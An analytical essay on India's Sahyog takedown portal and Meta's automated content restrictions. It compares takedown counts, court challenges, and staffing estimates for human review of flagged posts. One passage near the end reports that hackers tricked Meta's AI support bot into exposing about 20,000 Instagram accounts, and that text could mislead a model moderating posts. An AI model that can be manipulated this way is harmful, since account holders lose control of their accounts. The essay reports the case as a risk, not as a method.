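The legal threat is weaker than Meta's behaviour implies. Bar and Bench's *The Meta episode* points out that a court decides, one piece of content at a time, whether a platform has lost its immunity. If Meta ignored a notice about a lawful cartoon, it would lose protection only for that cartoon, and nobody could win damages over it. Immunity matters when the post is unlawful. The parliamentary committee found that, as of March 2026, the government had never carried out the threat. When a platform is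 slow, I4C talks to its staff and calls a meeting.

This reasoning works for a single cartoon but less well for thousands of notices, some of which concern real fraud. Meta would have to judge each one correctly within three hours, and immunity from lawsuits over posts wouldn't protect an employee from police questioning. Still, Pranesh Prakash, a co-founder of the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, told The Hindu that Meta was "unthinkingly removing content it is legally not even required to remove". A 2012 study by the group had found that platforms took down almost anything people complained about.

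X, formerly Twitter, does more of what Prakash wants. It reportedly ignores police notices against posts it considers lawful, and it has challenged Sahyog in court. It also tells users more. X told the journalist Sachin Gupta which two police forces wanted his posts removed, and it told another journalist, Anna M.M. Vetticad, that MeitY had ordered it to block one of her posts under section 69A. X still complies with many blocking orders, including a July 2025 order covering 2,355 accounts, which RSF says came with the threat of criminal sanctions. It differs mainly in how it treats section 79 notices.

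X has resisted takedown orders, and the government told the Delhi High Court that the company was "liable to lose" its safe harbour for leaving up posts by the journalist Rana Ayyub, according to ThePrint. Meta may think it is better off complying than facing legal bills like X's.

Meta is more selective in some other countries. Its *Content Restrictions Case studies* describes a request from Vietnam covering 100 pages and profiles. Meta restricted only 23 of them, even though refusing could have led Vietnam to limit access to Meta's services. The company can therefore review a government's list and reject most of it, but in India it has chosen, or feels forced, to let software carry out takedown orders without human review.

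### How many orders, and how many posts?

The published totals range from 2,312 to 5.44 million, mostly because they count different things. The Indian Express counted blocking orders. The Press Information Bureau (PIB), the government's press office, gave a count of links in its reply of 20 August. Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026) has the fullest report of that count. Meta counts the items it has restricted, and *Blocked, never told why* (Surya and Usmani) includes its newest figure.

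| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Total | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Express, in Dureja | Orders through Sahyog to 19 platforms | Oct 2024–Oct 2025 | 2,312 | 6 |
| Indian Express, in Dureja | Orders to Instagram, Facebook and YouTube | Mar–Jul 2026 | About 195,000 | 1,275 |
| PIB, in Business Today | Links sent for takedown | Mar–Jul 2026 | 298,000 | 1,950 |
| Meta, in The News Minute | Items restricted in India | Jul–Dec 2025 | 41,400 | 225 |
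| Meta, in Surya and Usmani | Items restricted in India | Jan–Jun 2026 | 5.44 million | 30,000 |

Dureja notes that one order can list hundreds of posts or accounts. Few of the recent orders can have been that long, because they would average only about 1.5 links each even if all 298,000 links went to the three platforms in the Indian Express count. Earlier orders were longer on average. According to ThePrint, notices through Sahyog had led to the removal of 16,484 links, apps and websites by July 2025, which is at least seven for each of the 2,312 orders that platforms had received by that October.

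The rise from six orders a day to 1,275 therefore overstates the increase in takedowns. Officers may have switched from listing many links in each order to sending single links, or the newspaper's source may have counted links and called them orders. Links are a better measure. The Hindu, cited by The Wire, found that the Home Ministry sent about 290 notices a day in its first year of issuing them directly. That appears to be a count of individual items, because it roughly matches the 111,185 items the ministry reported blocking by March 2025. If so, the daily number of links rose nearly sevenfold, from 290 to 1,950, which is steep but far less than the roughly two-hundredfold rise in orders.

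Even sevenfold may overstate the growth in requests, since agencies also sent them outside the portal. Gupta reports in *X Corp vs Sahyog Portal* that X alone received 29,118 government removal requests in the first half of 2025. That is more than Sahyog had carried to all platforms combined, so some of the portal's later growth may be requests that agencies used to send by other routes.

The bureau attributed 244,000 of the 298,000 links, or 82%, to state governments, and 51,000 to I4C. Alt News counts I4C's links within the states' share, but Business Today puts I4C among the other authorities. Business Today must be right. I4C belongs to the central Home Ministry, and taking the states' links from the total leaves 54,000, which has room for I4C's 51,000 and a few thousand from other ministries. (The state broadcaster's summary of the same statement adds to the confusion by giving the total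 as "over two URLs".)

I4C's 51,000 links come to about 330 a day, only slightly more than the 290 a day the Home Ministry sent in its first year. On these figures, nearly all the growth came from the states and their police.

Orders under section 69A seem to come on top of this. Madhyamam reports about 24,300 blocking orders in 2025, up from 12,600 in 2024. That series starts before Sahyog existed, so it probably counts section 69A orders. About 60% concerned X and a quarter Facebook and Instagram.

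The hardest figure to explain is Meta's own total of 5.44 million items restricted in India in the first half of 2026, 194 times as many as a year earlier. Even if all of the bureau's 298,000 links pointed to Facebook or Instagram and arrived before the end of June, they would make up only 5.5% of that total. Court orders and links from January and February would add more, but nowhere near five million. Most of the rest must be posts that Meta's software found, which fits both the company's explanation about identical copies and Iyer's finding that Meta now restricts posts without waiting for an order.

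For perhaps nineteen posts in twenty, no officer entered the link and no Meta employee looked at the post. Many of these posts may be scams rather than criticism, because fraudsters post the same fake advertisement thousands of times, and a single listed scam could produce a huge number of matches. Totals can be very large, as in Indonesia, where Meta restricted more than 23 million items in the second half of 2025. But Meta hasn't published a breakdown of the Indian matches by subject, so nobody outside the company can tell how many were scams and how many were satire.

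### Which posts disappeared?

Journalists have documented dozens of restrictions that are hard to connect with fraud or abuse. In May, the Environmental Reporting Collective, an international network of journalists, posted a video about a planned Google data centre in Andhra Pradesh. In the video, Dalit villagers, who belong to the lowest group in the caste system, described pressure to sell their land. Instagram hid it in India after four days and more than 2.5 million views, citing the authorities and section 79(3)(b). RSF reports that it stayed up on YouTube.

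Instagram took down a Scroll post about people in Kashmir who had received no compensation a decade after police pellets injured them. The same post stayed up on Facebook and Threads, so the cause was more likely an order naming the Instagram link than software searching all of Meta's platforms. Instagram also restricted a post by The Hindu about a woman whom security forces had blinded with pellets.

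The takedowns affected the protest movement most visibly. Saurav Das, a spokesperson for the Cockroach Janta Party, lost two Instagram posts from June. One was about his arrival in Bengaluru for a peaceful protest, and the other reported that the police had permitted the party's march in Delhi on 20 July. It is hard to see what law the second post broke. His colleague Ashutosh Ranka lost four videos, including one that showed police stopping food from reaching the protesters. In August, Instagram briefly restricted the account of Arvind Kejriwal, the former chief minister of Delhi. The Aam Aadmi Party, which he founded, complained that several of its posts had also disappeared.

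Sometimes Meta blocks a whole account or page. Shrishti Khanna, who makes political videos, found on 7 July that people in India could no longer see her Instagram account, which had 104,000 followers. She had received no message and found the reason, section 79(3)(b), by searching through the settings. *Can State Take Down Your Post Without Hearing?* (Unnikrishnan, 2026) reports that Facebook blocked the page of the news outlet Molitics across India on 29 March. Khanna and Molitics both went to the Delhi High Court.

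These cases come from people who complained, and scammers rarely go to reporters when their ads are removed, so the list can't show what share of takedowns is political. It does show that removals of political posts are more than rare accidents, and that the people affected seldom learn who objected or why.

The reel of Rahul Gandhi with C. Joseph Vijay, which Meta restored in May after an outcry, was one of several posts lost around Vijay's swearing-in as chief minister. A Congress leader in Goa complained on 11 May that a video of the ceremony was being blocked, and a member of Vijay's party lost a Facebook post about him. The ministry blamed the reel's removal on an internal error at Meta, but that error wouldn't explain the other posts. No agency is known to have listed a clip of the ceremony, but if one had, software could have hidden other posts that used the same footage. The ministry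 could then truthfully say that it had ordered nothing, because Sahyog belongs to the Home Ministry and dozens of other agencies can use it.

### Human judgement for whose posts?

The government publicly defended a system in which software carries out the state's takedown notices the day before Business Standard reported its request for human review. Officials wanted at least two people to check posts about prominent figures, but when a police officer submits a takedown notice for a comedian's reel through Sahyog, nobody at Meta has to watch it. An obvious criticism is that the government wants human judgement for its own posts but not for those it orders removed.

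A reasonable defence is that an officer has already looked at the reel and concluded that it broke the law, whereas nobody had looked at the "pro-Khalistan" announcement before Meta's software removed it. Different parts of the state are also involved. MeitY asked for human review, but the Home Ministry runs Sahyog, and most links come from the states, several of which are run by opposition parties. MeitY still shares responsibility for the arrangement because it wrote the three-hour deadline into the IT Rules.

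The government responded to the Indian Express's reporting through the PIB's Fact Check Unit, but did not address the charge of inconsistency. News On AIR's *Govt debunks article claiming content blocks surged during Delhi protests* (2026) reports that the unit called the newspaper's article misleading. The article had reported a surge in orders during the protests and linked Meta's automation to the new deadline.

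There is little evidence either way on whether orders surged during the protests. According to The Wire, a senior official told the Indian Express that a "considerable share" of the orders came as the protests gathered momentum, but the newspaper had no monthly figures. The protests in Delhi lasted from 6 June to 25 July, about a third of the five months. At a steady rate, about a third of the orders would have fallen in those weeks, which is itself a considerable share. The bureau could settle the question by publishing monthly totals, but it gave a five-month total, which is higher than the newspaper's and doesn't show whether there was a surge.

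The bureau also argued that the volume is small. It calculated that Indians post 78,703 pieces of content on Meta's platforms every 68 seconds, and that on average one of those may well be unlawful. That rate is almost exactly 100 million posts a day, so the figure probably began as a round estimate. The comparison makes 195,000 orders look modest, but it can't show that officers picked the right posts. Business Today's account adds that people can't realistically review so much content by hand, which is the main objection to the ministry's own request. That objection applies less to the notices, because they cover only 1,950 links a day.

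According to the bureau, Sahyog was connected to Meta's systems in 2025 at Meta's request. If so, the connection is older than the three-hour deadline, so the deadline can't have been the original reason for it. But a connection can deliver notices without software acting on them automatically. Meta's restrictions in India stayed in the tens of thousands in late 2025 and reached the millions only in the first half of 2026, so large-scale automatic hiding probably began around the time the deadline changed. The bureau may therefore be right about the connection and the newspaper right about the automatic hiding.

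The legal obligation Meta cites for its automatic restrictions applies in India to exact copies. For a link an officer has just entered, the rules set a deadline but let the company choose the method. Meta chose software, and the government has shown no sign of objecting.

The bureau said that most of the unlawful content I4C had flagged over two years involved international financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. But I4C sent only 17% of the links between March and July. The bureau described the 82% from the states only as "cybercrime and other unlawful online activity", which could describe any notice. Meta's *India* page suggests a different mix of content. More than half of the items Meta restricted in late 2025 were AI-generated content about local politicians that courts had ordered taken down.

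The last part of the reply is that only authorised officers can issue notices and that ministries and state governments review them periodically. Since October 2025, a notice has needed an official of at least joint secretary or director rank, or a police officer of at least deputy inspector general rank. These rules are a real safeguard, but there are two reasons not to rely on them. First, the notices that Sachin Gupta received through X came from inspectors, who are several ranks too junior, and he says senior officers in both districts told him they knew nothing about them. Second, the manual lists only 40 nodal officers, the officials who send requests for their agencies. Spread evenly, 298,000 links would give each of them about 49 a day, weekends included. At five minutes a link, that is about four hours of reading every day on top of their other work. The list may have grown since,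 but officers can upload links in bulk and don't have to include evidence, which suggests that many links get much less than five minutes.

The agency that sent the notice, or the government above it, conducts the periodic review after the post has been removed. Neither the bureau nor any ministry appears to have published how many notices were withdrawn as a result of these reviews. The reviews may not cover posts that software matched by itself, because no notice names them.

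Overall, the charge of inconsistency holds, although the state's process does involve a person when an officer enters a link. That officer is the accuser. In August, officials asked Meta for a stricter check by a second person who understands the post and can still leave it up.

### What have the courts done?

X, which brought the main case, argues that section 79(3)(b) gives officials no power to block content and that they must use section 69A, which requires a committee and written reasons. On 24 September 2025 Justice M. Nagaprasanna of the Karnataka High Court dismissed the petition, calling Sahyog "an instrument of public good". X replied that the ruling would let "millions of police officers" issue arbitrary orders, according to Scroll.in. A month later the government restricted the power to senior ranks, which weakens that objection but does not address the argument about section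 69A. X appealed, and Informist's *HC notice to govt on X plea against content blocking orders* (2026) reports that two judges of the same court asked the government to respond on 10 March 2026.

The courts hearing X's appeal and three related cases haven't had the chance to rule, because the Supreme Court stayed all four on 22 July (Supreme Court of India, *Union of India versus Digipub News India Foundation*, 2026). The related cases are an appeal by Digipub, an association of digital news outlets, and petitions in Bombay by the comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani. The central government wants the Supreme Court to take over all four cases, and the judges set the next hearing for 10 August.

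The Tech Trace reviewed the government's petition in *SC stays challenges to Section 79(3)(b) content takedown regime*. The government argues that the high courts in Karnataka and Bombay have read *Shreya Singhal* in opposite ways, and that one court should settle the law for the whole country. The decisions conflict less than the government claims because they concern different rules. The Karnataka court upheld the rule on how platforms must respond to takedown notices. The Bombay court had struck down a rule that let a government fact-check unit declare news about the central government false. A judge could consistently agree with both decisions. A single national ruling would still help users and platforms, but until it comes, the stay stops the challenges while the notices continue.

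The delay has lasted through the autumn. Benwal (2026) reports in *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra* that the Bombay High Court adjourned its two cases indefinitely on 11 September. The adjournment suggests that the stay was still in force. In a separate case about deepfakes, the Gujarat High Court had directed X to join Sahyog. On 14 August, X asked the court to modify that direction, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026).

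On 15 October the Supreme Court of India proposed a larger role for the portal in an order on child sexual abuse material, *Just Rights For Children Alliance vs S. Harish* (2026). The order discusses a national database of fingerprints and links that would help platforms find known images, and considers Sahyog in connection with it. The judges wrote that their expectations of the portal were "much more than what it is", according to Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026). Known abuse images are the best case for automatic removal because they are illegal whatever the caption. The order also covers notice, complaints and safeguards for the database, but it doesn't decide whether police may use the same portal against a political video, which is the question in the stayed cases.

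The Youth Congress petition in the Delhi High Court could bring that question back sooner, because it isn't one of the four cases that the Supreme Court stayed in July. The petition alleges that Meta's systems have become a tool for suppressing lawful political speech, Sinha writes. But the Supreme Court has also been asked by the government to take over future challenges to the IT Rules, so the government may try to move this one before the Delhi judges decide it.

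## Where could human reviewers be placed, and how many would it take?

Meta can afford human review in India if people check only the posts that software flags for removal. On rough assumptions, 50 to 130 people could read every link that Indian agencies send, and a few hundred to a few thousand could check what Meta's own systems flag. Choosing which posts they should see is harder. Several plausible arrangements would not have prevented the removal of the "pro-Khalistan" announcement.

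### Which posts should a person see?

Under the broadest version of the request, a person would approve every removal. Anyone who read the announcement would have seen that it reported arrests. But harmful posts would stay up until someone reviewed them, which might take ten minutes on a quiet morning and a day or more after a riot. Meta could instead hide flagged posts at once and have a person confirm each decision within hours, though legitimate posts would then disappear until they were reviewed. It makes sense to hide suspected child sexual abuse material before review, but to leave a post about an extradition up until someone has checked it.

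Prokerala's *Govt asks Meta to align content policies with Indian laws* (2026), an IANS news agency story, reports that the government wanted human oversight to improve accountability as well as prevent errors. Requiring reviewers to write down their reasons would help with accountability, since the ministry spent weeks asking Meta why Modi's video had disappeared.

Reviewing only the posts that a classifier scores as uncertain is much cheaper, but it works only if the classifier's mistakes are among those posts. A keyword rule produces no score, so if the officials were right that such a rule was the cause, their example would never have reached a reviewer. A classifier that had learned to treat "pro-Khalistan" as near-certain proof of a violation would not have sent it to a reviewer either.

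Meta could also have a person read every flagged post on subjects where software tends to confuse reporting with praise, such as terrorism and separatism. That would have kept the announcement up whatever its score. A list of protected accounts would have done so only if the department was on it, and would not have protected a local reporter who posted the same sentence.

Meta could also choose posts for human review by audience size. Iyer describes a reel of a woman clinging to a pole while police tried to detain her at the October protest in Delhi. It had more than 11 million views when Instagram restricted it in India the next day. If Meta required a person to review anything with over a million views before hiding it, the extra work would be small, because few posts get that many views.

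If human reviewers handle only appeals, they see only the posts whose owners complain. Harmful posts that the software catches come down immediately, but a wrongly removed news report may be stale by the time it returns. Appeals also don't reveal harmful posts that the software missed. For those, Meta relies on users' reports, which can take a while. The Wire recounts that the BBC reported an advert to Instagram and heard 24 hours later that the company's review team had decided to leave it up. Meta later told the BBC that its review process may not detect every violation.

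Auditors look for repeated errors. Before adding a word to a list, Meta could run it against the previous week's posts and have someone read 200 of the matches. In the invented example, where 98% of the posts containing a listed word were legitimate, about 196 of the 200 would be harmless, and a sensible employee would reject the word. A daily check of newly blocked hashtags would also have found #ResignModi.

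| Where a person acts | Errors it catches | How long a flagged harmful post stays up | Would it have saved the "pro-Khalistan" post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every removal | Most misreadings by software | Until someone reviews it | Yes, if the reviewer understood the post and the rule |
| On uncertain scores only | Borderline mistakes, but no confident ones | No time if the score is high, otherwise until review | Only if a classifier had been unsure |
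| On chosen topics | Misreadings within those topics | Until review | Yes, if terrorism or separatism was a chosen topic |
| On chosen accounts | Mistakes that affect those accounts | Until review on those accounts | Only if the department was on the list |
| On appeal | Mistakes that users contest | No time | It could have been restored later |
| In audits of samples and word lists | Mistakes that repeat | No time | Yes, if the audit came before the word went on the list |

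Only an audit repairs the filter itself. With the others, the same bad entry keeps sending work to the reviewers.

### How many people would Meta's own removals take?

The illustrative numbers below start from the government press office's estimate, which comes to about 100 million Indian posts a day on Meta's platforms. Business Today puts Meta's Indian audience at about 600 million, so that is about one post a day for every six users.

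Suppose a reviewer works 6.5 hours a day after breaks, or 390 minutes. Then

*reviewers on duty each day = posts × share flagged × minutes per post / 390*

If software flags 0.1% of posts and each takes a minute to review, Meta would need 100,000 / 390, or about 256, reviewers on duty each day. To cover every day of the week with staff who work five days, and with 15% of them away on leave, ill or in training at any time, it would need to employ about 1.65 people for each one on duty.

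| Share of posts checked | Posts a day | Reviewers on duty each day | Employees needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 256 | 420 |
| 1% | 1 million | 2,564 | 4,220 |
| Every post | 100 million | 256,410 | 422,000 |

The last row shows why the press office could say that people can't review everything by hand. But officials asked for a check on takedowns, and Meta said in January 2025 that it removed less than 1% of the content posted each day. If the share is similar in India, reviewing every removal at a minute a post would take at most about as many reviewers as the second row shows.

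A minute is more than enough to review a two-word insult but far too short for a ten-minute video in Bengali. At three minutes a post, all the staffing estimates would triple. If two reviewers also had to agree on each post, the estimates would be six times as high.

Covering several languages takes more reviewers, because a Hindi reviewer with nothing to do can't help with a queue in Tamil. Surges in flagged posts are a bigger problem. Suppose Meta employs enough people to check 110,000 posts a day when software normally flags 100,000, and then a riot triples the flags for a week. By the end of the week, 1.33 million posts are waiting. Once flags return to normal, the reviewers can clear only 10,000 of those posts a day, so the backlog takes 133 days to clear.

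A company would avoid that by hiring temporary staff, raising the threshold so that software flagged fewer posts, or letting software decide alone until the week was over. The third choice is the easiest, but it would suspend human review in the week when posts about the riot mattered most. A serious commitment to human review would have to include a plan for surges.

### How many people would the government's links take?

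Meta could also have a person review links sent through Sahyog before blocking them. If a reviewer spends ten minutes opening each link, reading the notice and comparing the post with the law it allegedly breaks, the roughly 1,950 links that agencies send each day would require 19,500 minutes of work, which would take 50 reviewers a day.

The three-hour deadline raises this number because a notice about a post in Kannada can arrive at 2 am, so each language needs reviewers on duty around the clock. Suppose half the links are in Hindi and the other half are spread over 11 other languages. Hindi would need 25 reviewers a day. The other languages would need another 25 if links arrived evenly, but keeping two people on each of three shifts in all 11 languages would take 66. That makes 91 reviewers on duty each day, or about 127 employees working five-day weeks, before allowing for leave. Staff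 who read two languages would reduce the number needed.

Bulk uploads further raise the number of reviewers needed. A reviewer can get through 18 links in three hours, so if 1,000 arrive at once, Meta would need 56 people with no other work. Under the old 36-hour deadline, six extra people on each shift could have handled the same list.

Meta could reduce the work by sorting the links first. Five reviewers could check all 1,950 in a day at one minute each, which is enough for most copies of a fake investment advert. If one link in five then needed a full ten minutes, Meta would need ten more reviewers. Fifteen reviewers a day is a trivial expense for Meta, whose revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so cost can't explain why nobody reads these orders. The reviewers would still be useless if Meta hid every post regardless of what they found.

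Reviewing the copies that Meta's software finds by itself would be a separate job. Meta restricted about 30,000 items a day in India in the first half of 2026, and spending a minute on each would take 77 reviewers. Checking a random 1% would take less than one reviewer's time. If 5% of the restrictions were wrong, a day's sample of 300 items would contain about 15 mistakes, and a month of samples would measure the error rate to within about half a percentage point. The IT Rules already require a periodic review of this software's accuracy, so Meta may already have an error rate, and publishing it would resolve much of the dispute.

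### Is Meta hiring reviewers or replacing them?

Meta is replacing its human reviewers. Before India's 2024 general election, the company said it had 15,000 content reviewers worldwide, working in more than 70 languages, 20 of them Indian. It doesn't appear to have published how many of those reviewers handled Indian posts. If software flagged 1% of Indian posts, reviewing them would have taken the 4,220 employees in the illustration, more than a quarter of that workforce.

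In January 2025 Kaplan, who led Meta's team in Delhi the following year, announced that its automated systems would focus on serious violations such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud. For lesser violations, Meta would generally wait for a user to report a post, and its systems would need a higher level of confidence before removing anything. Kaplan estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. These changes should have reduced wrongful removals of rude or tasteless posts. They gave less protection to the "pro-Khalistan" announcement, because the software still searches for terrorism.

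In March 2026, Meta announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI for enforcement and rely less on the outside contractors who supply many of its reviewers (Meta, 2026). AI would take over repetitive work, such as reviewing graphic content, and areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as drug sales. People would keep the "most complex, high-impact decisions". Meta's examples of these include appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police, but not the removal of a single post.

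In June the Financial Times reported that the change was speeding up. According to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story, four people familiar with the plans said that large language models had taken over about half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers. Meta expected to cut human review further by the end of the year, by more than 90% for some kinds of content, and to save billions of dollars a year. People still usually handled appeals.

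The 90% figure changed as other outlets repeated it. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) limited the figure to certain formats in its text but not in its headline. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, applied the figure to staff instead of work and expected AI to make virtually all decisions on posts and adverts. The version limited to certain formats is more reliable because it matches the summary of the original report. If AI took over 90% of the work done by the 2,564 daily reviewers in the illustration, 256 would be left. In August, officials were therefore asking Meta to reverse a shift to AI review that it had sped up that year.

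Meta could reasonably reply that a language model that reads the whole post could probably distinguish a report of an extradition from a tribute, even at 3 am in Kannada. That would fix the error in the officials' example without the human review they asked for. But software that follows written instructions can be tricked. Hutchinson notes that hackers had recently got into about 20,000 Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support bot. People may also be able to write text that misleads a model reviewing posts.

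More human reviewers might not satisfy the ministry either. Outlook Business reported that government sources had complained to ANI that offshore moderation teams often fail to understand Indian languages and culture. An English-speaking contractor in another country would provide human review but might still mistake "pro-Khalistan" for praise.

### What is the work like?

Hiring thousands of Indians to read flagged posts would create unpleasant jobs. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, a blog post from APC, an international network of digital rights groups, describes moderation as long dependent on underpaid people and "outsourced trauma". Some contractors who reviewed Facebook posts in Hyderabad told Reuters in 2019 that the work was badly paid and sometimes traumatic. One team had a target of about 2,000 posts per eight-hour shift.

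That is about 14 seconds a post. At that pace, 50 people could check 100,000 posts a day, compared with the 256 people in the illustration. A company under pressure to provide human review cheaply could therefore speed up its reviewers, who would then approve whatever the software suggested. Officials insisted in August that review be more than a formality, but that would be hard to enforce without a minimum time per post or a limit on daily targets.

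APC's argument also conflicts with Meta's staff cuts. Meta announced 8,000 layoffs in May 2026, including people on the integrity teams that deal with abuse, and APC expects users in South Asia to suffer most because enforcement and appeals there were already slow and understaffed. It cites the rise in hate speech on X after Elon Musk cut much of that company's safety staff, but X also changed its rules and reinstated banned accounts at the time, so the staff cuts were not the only cause. There is a good case for automating some of this work, such as identifying known abuse videos, so that nobody has to watch them again to confirm that they are illegal.

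### Does "ringfencing" help anyone else?

Meta has clearly agreed to only one form of human review, which covers prominent accounts. *Meta to Appear Before Indian Govt in 7-10 Days* (2026) reports that Krishnan said on the record that Meta had established new protocols for these accounts as of 28 July, the day of the block. Sources told NDTV that only senior Meta officials would vet posts from such accounts, with at least two reviewing each decision (*After Row Over PM Modi's Video, Meta Writes To Centre, Outlines Safeguards*). Meta has not published the list of accounts or the rules for getting onto it.

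It is also unclear whether the protocol covers legal restrictions. If it applies only when Meta enforces its own Community Standards, it probably wouldn't have prevented the blocking of Modi's video, which was replaced by a "legal request" notice. Instagram also briefly restricted Arvind Kejriwal's account in August, after the protocol began. Kejriwal, a former chief minister of Delhi, is prominent by any ordinary definition, so either he wasn't on the list, senior staff approved the restriction, or the protocol doesn't cover the system that restricted his account.

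Meta has for years run a similar programme, called cross-check, which gives certain users' posts extra human review before Meta removes them. The Wall Street Journal revealed in 2021 that it had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. In December 2022 the Oversight Board criticised the programme, finding that Meta had built it more to protect its business interests than to protect important speech, and that reviews took more than five days on average. Posts that broke the rules stayed up during the review, when most of their viewers were likely to see them.

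The Board wanted Meta to choose accounts by public criteria, to list business partners separately from people whose speech matters to the public, and to hide the most harmful posts while reviewers considered them. In March 2023 Meta agreed to 26 of the 32 recommendations, at least in part. It refused to mark the listed accounts publicly, arguing that this could make them targets, so outsiders still can't tell who gets the extra review. The same is true of the Indian list.

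Cross-check is only supposed to make Meta more careful in deciding whether a post breaks its rules. Under its separate exceptions for newsworthy posts, Meta may leave up a public figure's post that does break the rules, while showing it to fewer people, if the public interest in seeing it outweighs the harm. In practice, a five-day wait under cross-check can amount to such an exception.

There is a good case for ringfencing a list of accounts for human review. When Facebook hides a prime minister's video, millions of citizens lose access to something they have a strong interest in seeing, and rumours about the reason spread quickly. Ringfencing would also take few staff. If the list had 10,000 accounts that each posted five times a day, and software flagged 1% of the posts, there would be 500 posts a day to review. Having two reviewers spend ten minutes each on every flagged post would take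 up the working day of 26 people.

But those accounts would produce only 0.05% of the 100 million daily posts. If software flagged everyone's posts at the same rate, 99.95% of flagged posts would get no extra protection. Ordinary users' posts would still be removed by mistake, and Meta would stop hearing from the people whose complaints it finds hardest to ignore. The ministry took up automated takedowns only after one affected the Prime Minister. If ministers' posts are no longer taken down, officials will have less reason to care how well the filters work.

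The objection is more serious in India because some people on the list may also want other people's posts removed. The Wire reports that Hyderabad Police registered a case against Arun Srinivas, the head of Meta in India, over Facebook videos that allegedly showed Modi in an "abusive manner". Meta's executives also faced a summons for hiding a video of the Prime Minister. Both pressures push Meta to protect Modi's posts and remove those that mock him.

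A secret list also makes it harder for Meta to answer accusations of favouritism. Sinha writes that in late November, during a Youth Congress campaign against Meta, billboards in Karnataka showed Zuckerberg in the uniform of the Hindu nationalist organisation behind Modi's party. Meta could answer part of the charge by publishing a rule for who is on the list, such as every member of parliament, recognised party and registered news outlet.

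Meta could also choose posts for review by how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do, whoever wrote them. One branch of its cross-check system already works roughly this way. That branch ranks posts from all users by factors such as the sensitivity of the topic, the likely audience and the chance that the software is wrong, and sends the highest-ranked ones to reviewers. The "pro-Khalistan" announcement and a newspaper's report of the same extraditions would both have had a fair chance of review under such a system.

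## Does human review reduce wrongful takedowns?

Human review can prevent wrongful takedowns if the reviewer understands the post, has the time and authority to overrule the software, and applies a sound rule. Outsiders can't tell how many it prevents, because Meta doesn't publish separate error rates for its reviewers and its software. The official who told Business Standard that human review would have prevented the takedown of the "pro-Khalistan" announcement was too confident, because in a similar case four years earlier, two people who could read the post both misjudged it.

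### Two reviewers and an Urdu newspaper

In January 2022, an Urdu-language newspaper in India reported on Facebook that the Taliban planned to reopen schools and colleges to women and girls. A Meta reviewer removed the post under the policy on dangerous organisations, and Meta gave the page two strikes, one of them severe. The newspaper appealed, but a second Urdu-speaking reviewer also found that the post broke the policy, according to the Oversight Board. Meta then put the post in a queue for catching mistaken removals, but it had fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers for that queue, and none reviewed it. The Board later found that the removal contradicted Meta's policy, which permits reporting on terrorist groups.

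The newspaper's post and the extradition announcement were both factual reports about people whom Meta treats as dangerous. A human reviewer might have trusted a government department more than a newspaper, and so may well have left the announcement up. But the Urdu case shows that a reviewer who knows the language can still mistake a report for praise.

The reviewers may have made the mistake because they were rushed or because the definition of praise was vague. More time would help only if they were rushed, and it would not correct a flawed rule like the one on "shaheed".

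It is sometimes unclear whether the rule is at fault. In December 2024, Meta's software removed within minutes a post quoting a speech by the leader of HTS, a Syrian rebel group on Meta's list. The speech urged fighters to save their bullets for the enemy, and the group captured Damascus the next day. Meta upheld the removal on appeal, according to the Oversight Board. The post plausibly broke the rule, but it also gave people in Damascus notice that an army was coming.

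An invented example shows how these conditions combine. Suppose software flags 100 harmless posts, and a badly written rule requires removing 20 of them. Reviewers understand 70% of the other 80, which is 56 posts, and overrule the software on three-quarters of those, saving 42. The remaining 58 still come down. If Meta gave reviewers enough time and authority to overrule the software whenever they understood the post, they would save 56. To save the other 44, Meta would have to hire people who know the languages and politics better, and rewrite the rule.

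### A wrong decision that software repeated

In the Oversight Board's *Colombian Police Cartoon* case, decided in September 2022, a human reviewer's mistake led to an automated takedown. In 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that parodied the national police crest by showing three officers beating someone on the ground. A reviewer wrongly added the image to one of Meta's media matching banks. In January 2022, 16 months after the post, Meta's software matched the cartoon to the bank and removed it.

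The bank also triggered the removal of other people's copies of the cartoon. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won. Each successful appeal restored one copy but left the image in the bank, where it could trigger further removals. The user who went to the Board was one of the few who had lost, because Meta decided on appeal that the cartoon broke a different rule, against incitement to violence. Meta took the image out of the bank only after the Board took up the case.

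Meta had therefore decided about 210 appeals correctly without undoing the one wrong decision. The Board advised Meta to re-examine a bank entry when many users appeal and win, and to publish error rates for its banks.

Meta now does something like the first. According to its *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the EU from January to June 2025, Meta tracks how many appeals it receives and how many succeed, and it reviews a bank entry again if the entry shows "abnormal signals". Before launching a new matching system or AI tool, Meta also runs it without letting it act, and people check what it would have removed. The report doesn't define "abnormal" or give an error rate for the banks.

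This safeguard also depends on users being able to appeal. The Indian legal restriction notices that Alt News examined offered no appeal, so a wrong match in that system could keep removing posts without producing the signal Meta looks for.

### What happens when people and models judge the same posts?

Meta has the data to answer this question. In an earlier case about its dangerous organisations policy, the company acknowledged that it tracks error rates separately for moderators and automation, but it refused to share them with the Oversight Board. Outside researchers therefore have to run their own tests, and several recent tests address narrower questions.

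*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,854 US adults each looked at 15 pairs of posts and picked the post in each pair that was more likely to break a policy resembling X's. Several reasoning models judged the same pairs, and people and models tended to find the same ones difficult. This suggests that a post that confuses a model may confuse a person too. The experiment doesn't show whether people or models make fewer wrongful removals, because the participants were members of an online survey panel and comparing two posts is a different task from deciding whether to remove one.

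One popular idea is to send people only the doubtful posts. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) tests a way to find these posts by predicting when a language model's moderation decision is likely to be wrong. The method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than existing measures of a model's uncertainty. But a platform gains from it only if its reviewers do better than the model on those posts, which are probably the hardest for the reviewers too.

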